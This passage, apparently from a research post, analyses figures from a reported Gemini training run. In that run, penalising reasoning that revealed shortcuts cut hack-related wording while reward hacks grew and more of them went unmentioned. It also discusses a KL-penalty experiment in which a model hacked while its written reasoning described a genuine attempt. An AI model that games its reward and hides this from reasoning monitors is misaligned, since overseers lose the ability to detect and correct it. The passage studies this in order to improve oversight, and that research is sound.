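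Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often words related to hacking appeared. Solution features associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% fall is easy to misread because it refers to words. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and mentioned 89 of them. If the total rose by 26%, to 126, it would have mentioned about 80 at the end, roughly a tenth fewer, and left out about 46, roughly four times as many as before. This is a rough estimate, since features associated with hacking don't count hacks directly. But it suggests that the model mostly wrote less about its shortcuts, and that someone who judged the run by its vocabulary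 would have thought the problem was shrinking when it was probably growing.

Ofria deleted organisms that replicated faster in the test, but the simulation kept rewarding the tasks that made them fast. Google's run penalized reasoning that revealed a shortcut, but the shortcut itself presumably still helped the model earn its reward. In both cases, the visible sign of the trait became rarer without the trait itself becoming rarer. However, Ofria's organisms had to behave differently in the test than in the population, whereas Google's model did not need to distinguish between situations because it could take a shortcut and omit it from its reasoning within the same attempt.

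Unlike Ofria's anecdote, Google's evidence also included a comparison: hack-related wording stayed roughly constant in a similar run after the reasoning was no longer visible. This supports the view that the penalty caused the decline. The evidence comes from a small run that was not part of any production model, so the exact percentages may not hold elsewhere.

Models can also stop describing their shortcuts when nobody has penalised those descriptions. Some experiments in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* included a KL penalty during training, which discourages a model from moving far from the outputs it would have produced before training. The model still learned to hack, but its written reasoning described a real attempt to solve the problem. Perhaps the original model rarely wrote about cheating, so describing a hack honestly incurred a larger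 penalty than conventional reasoning did.
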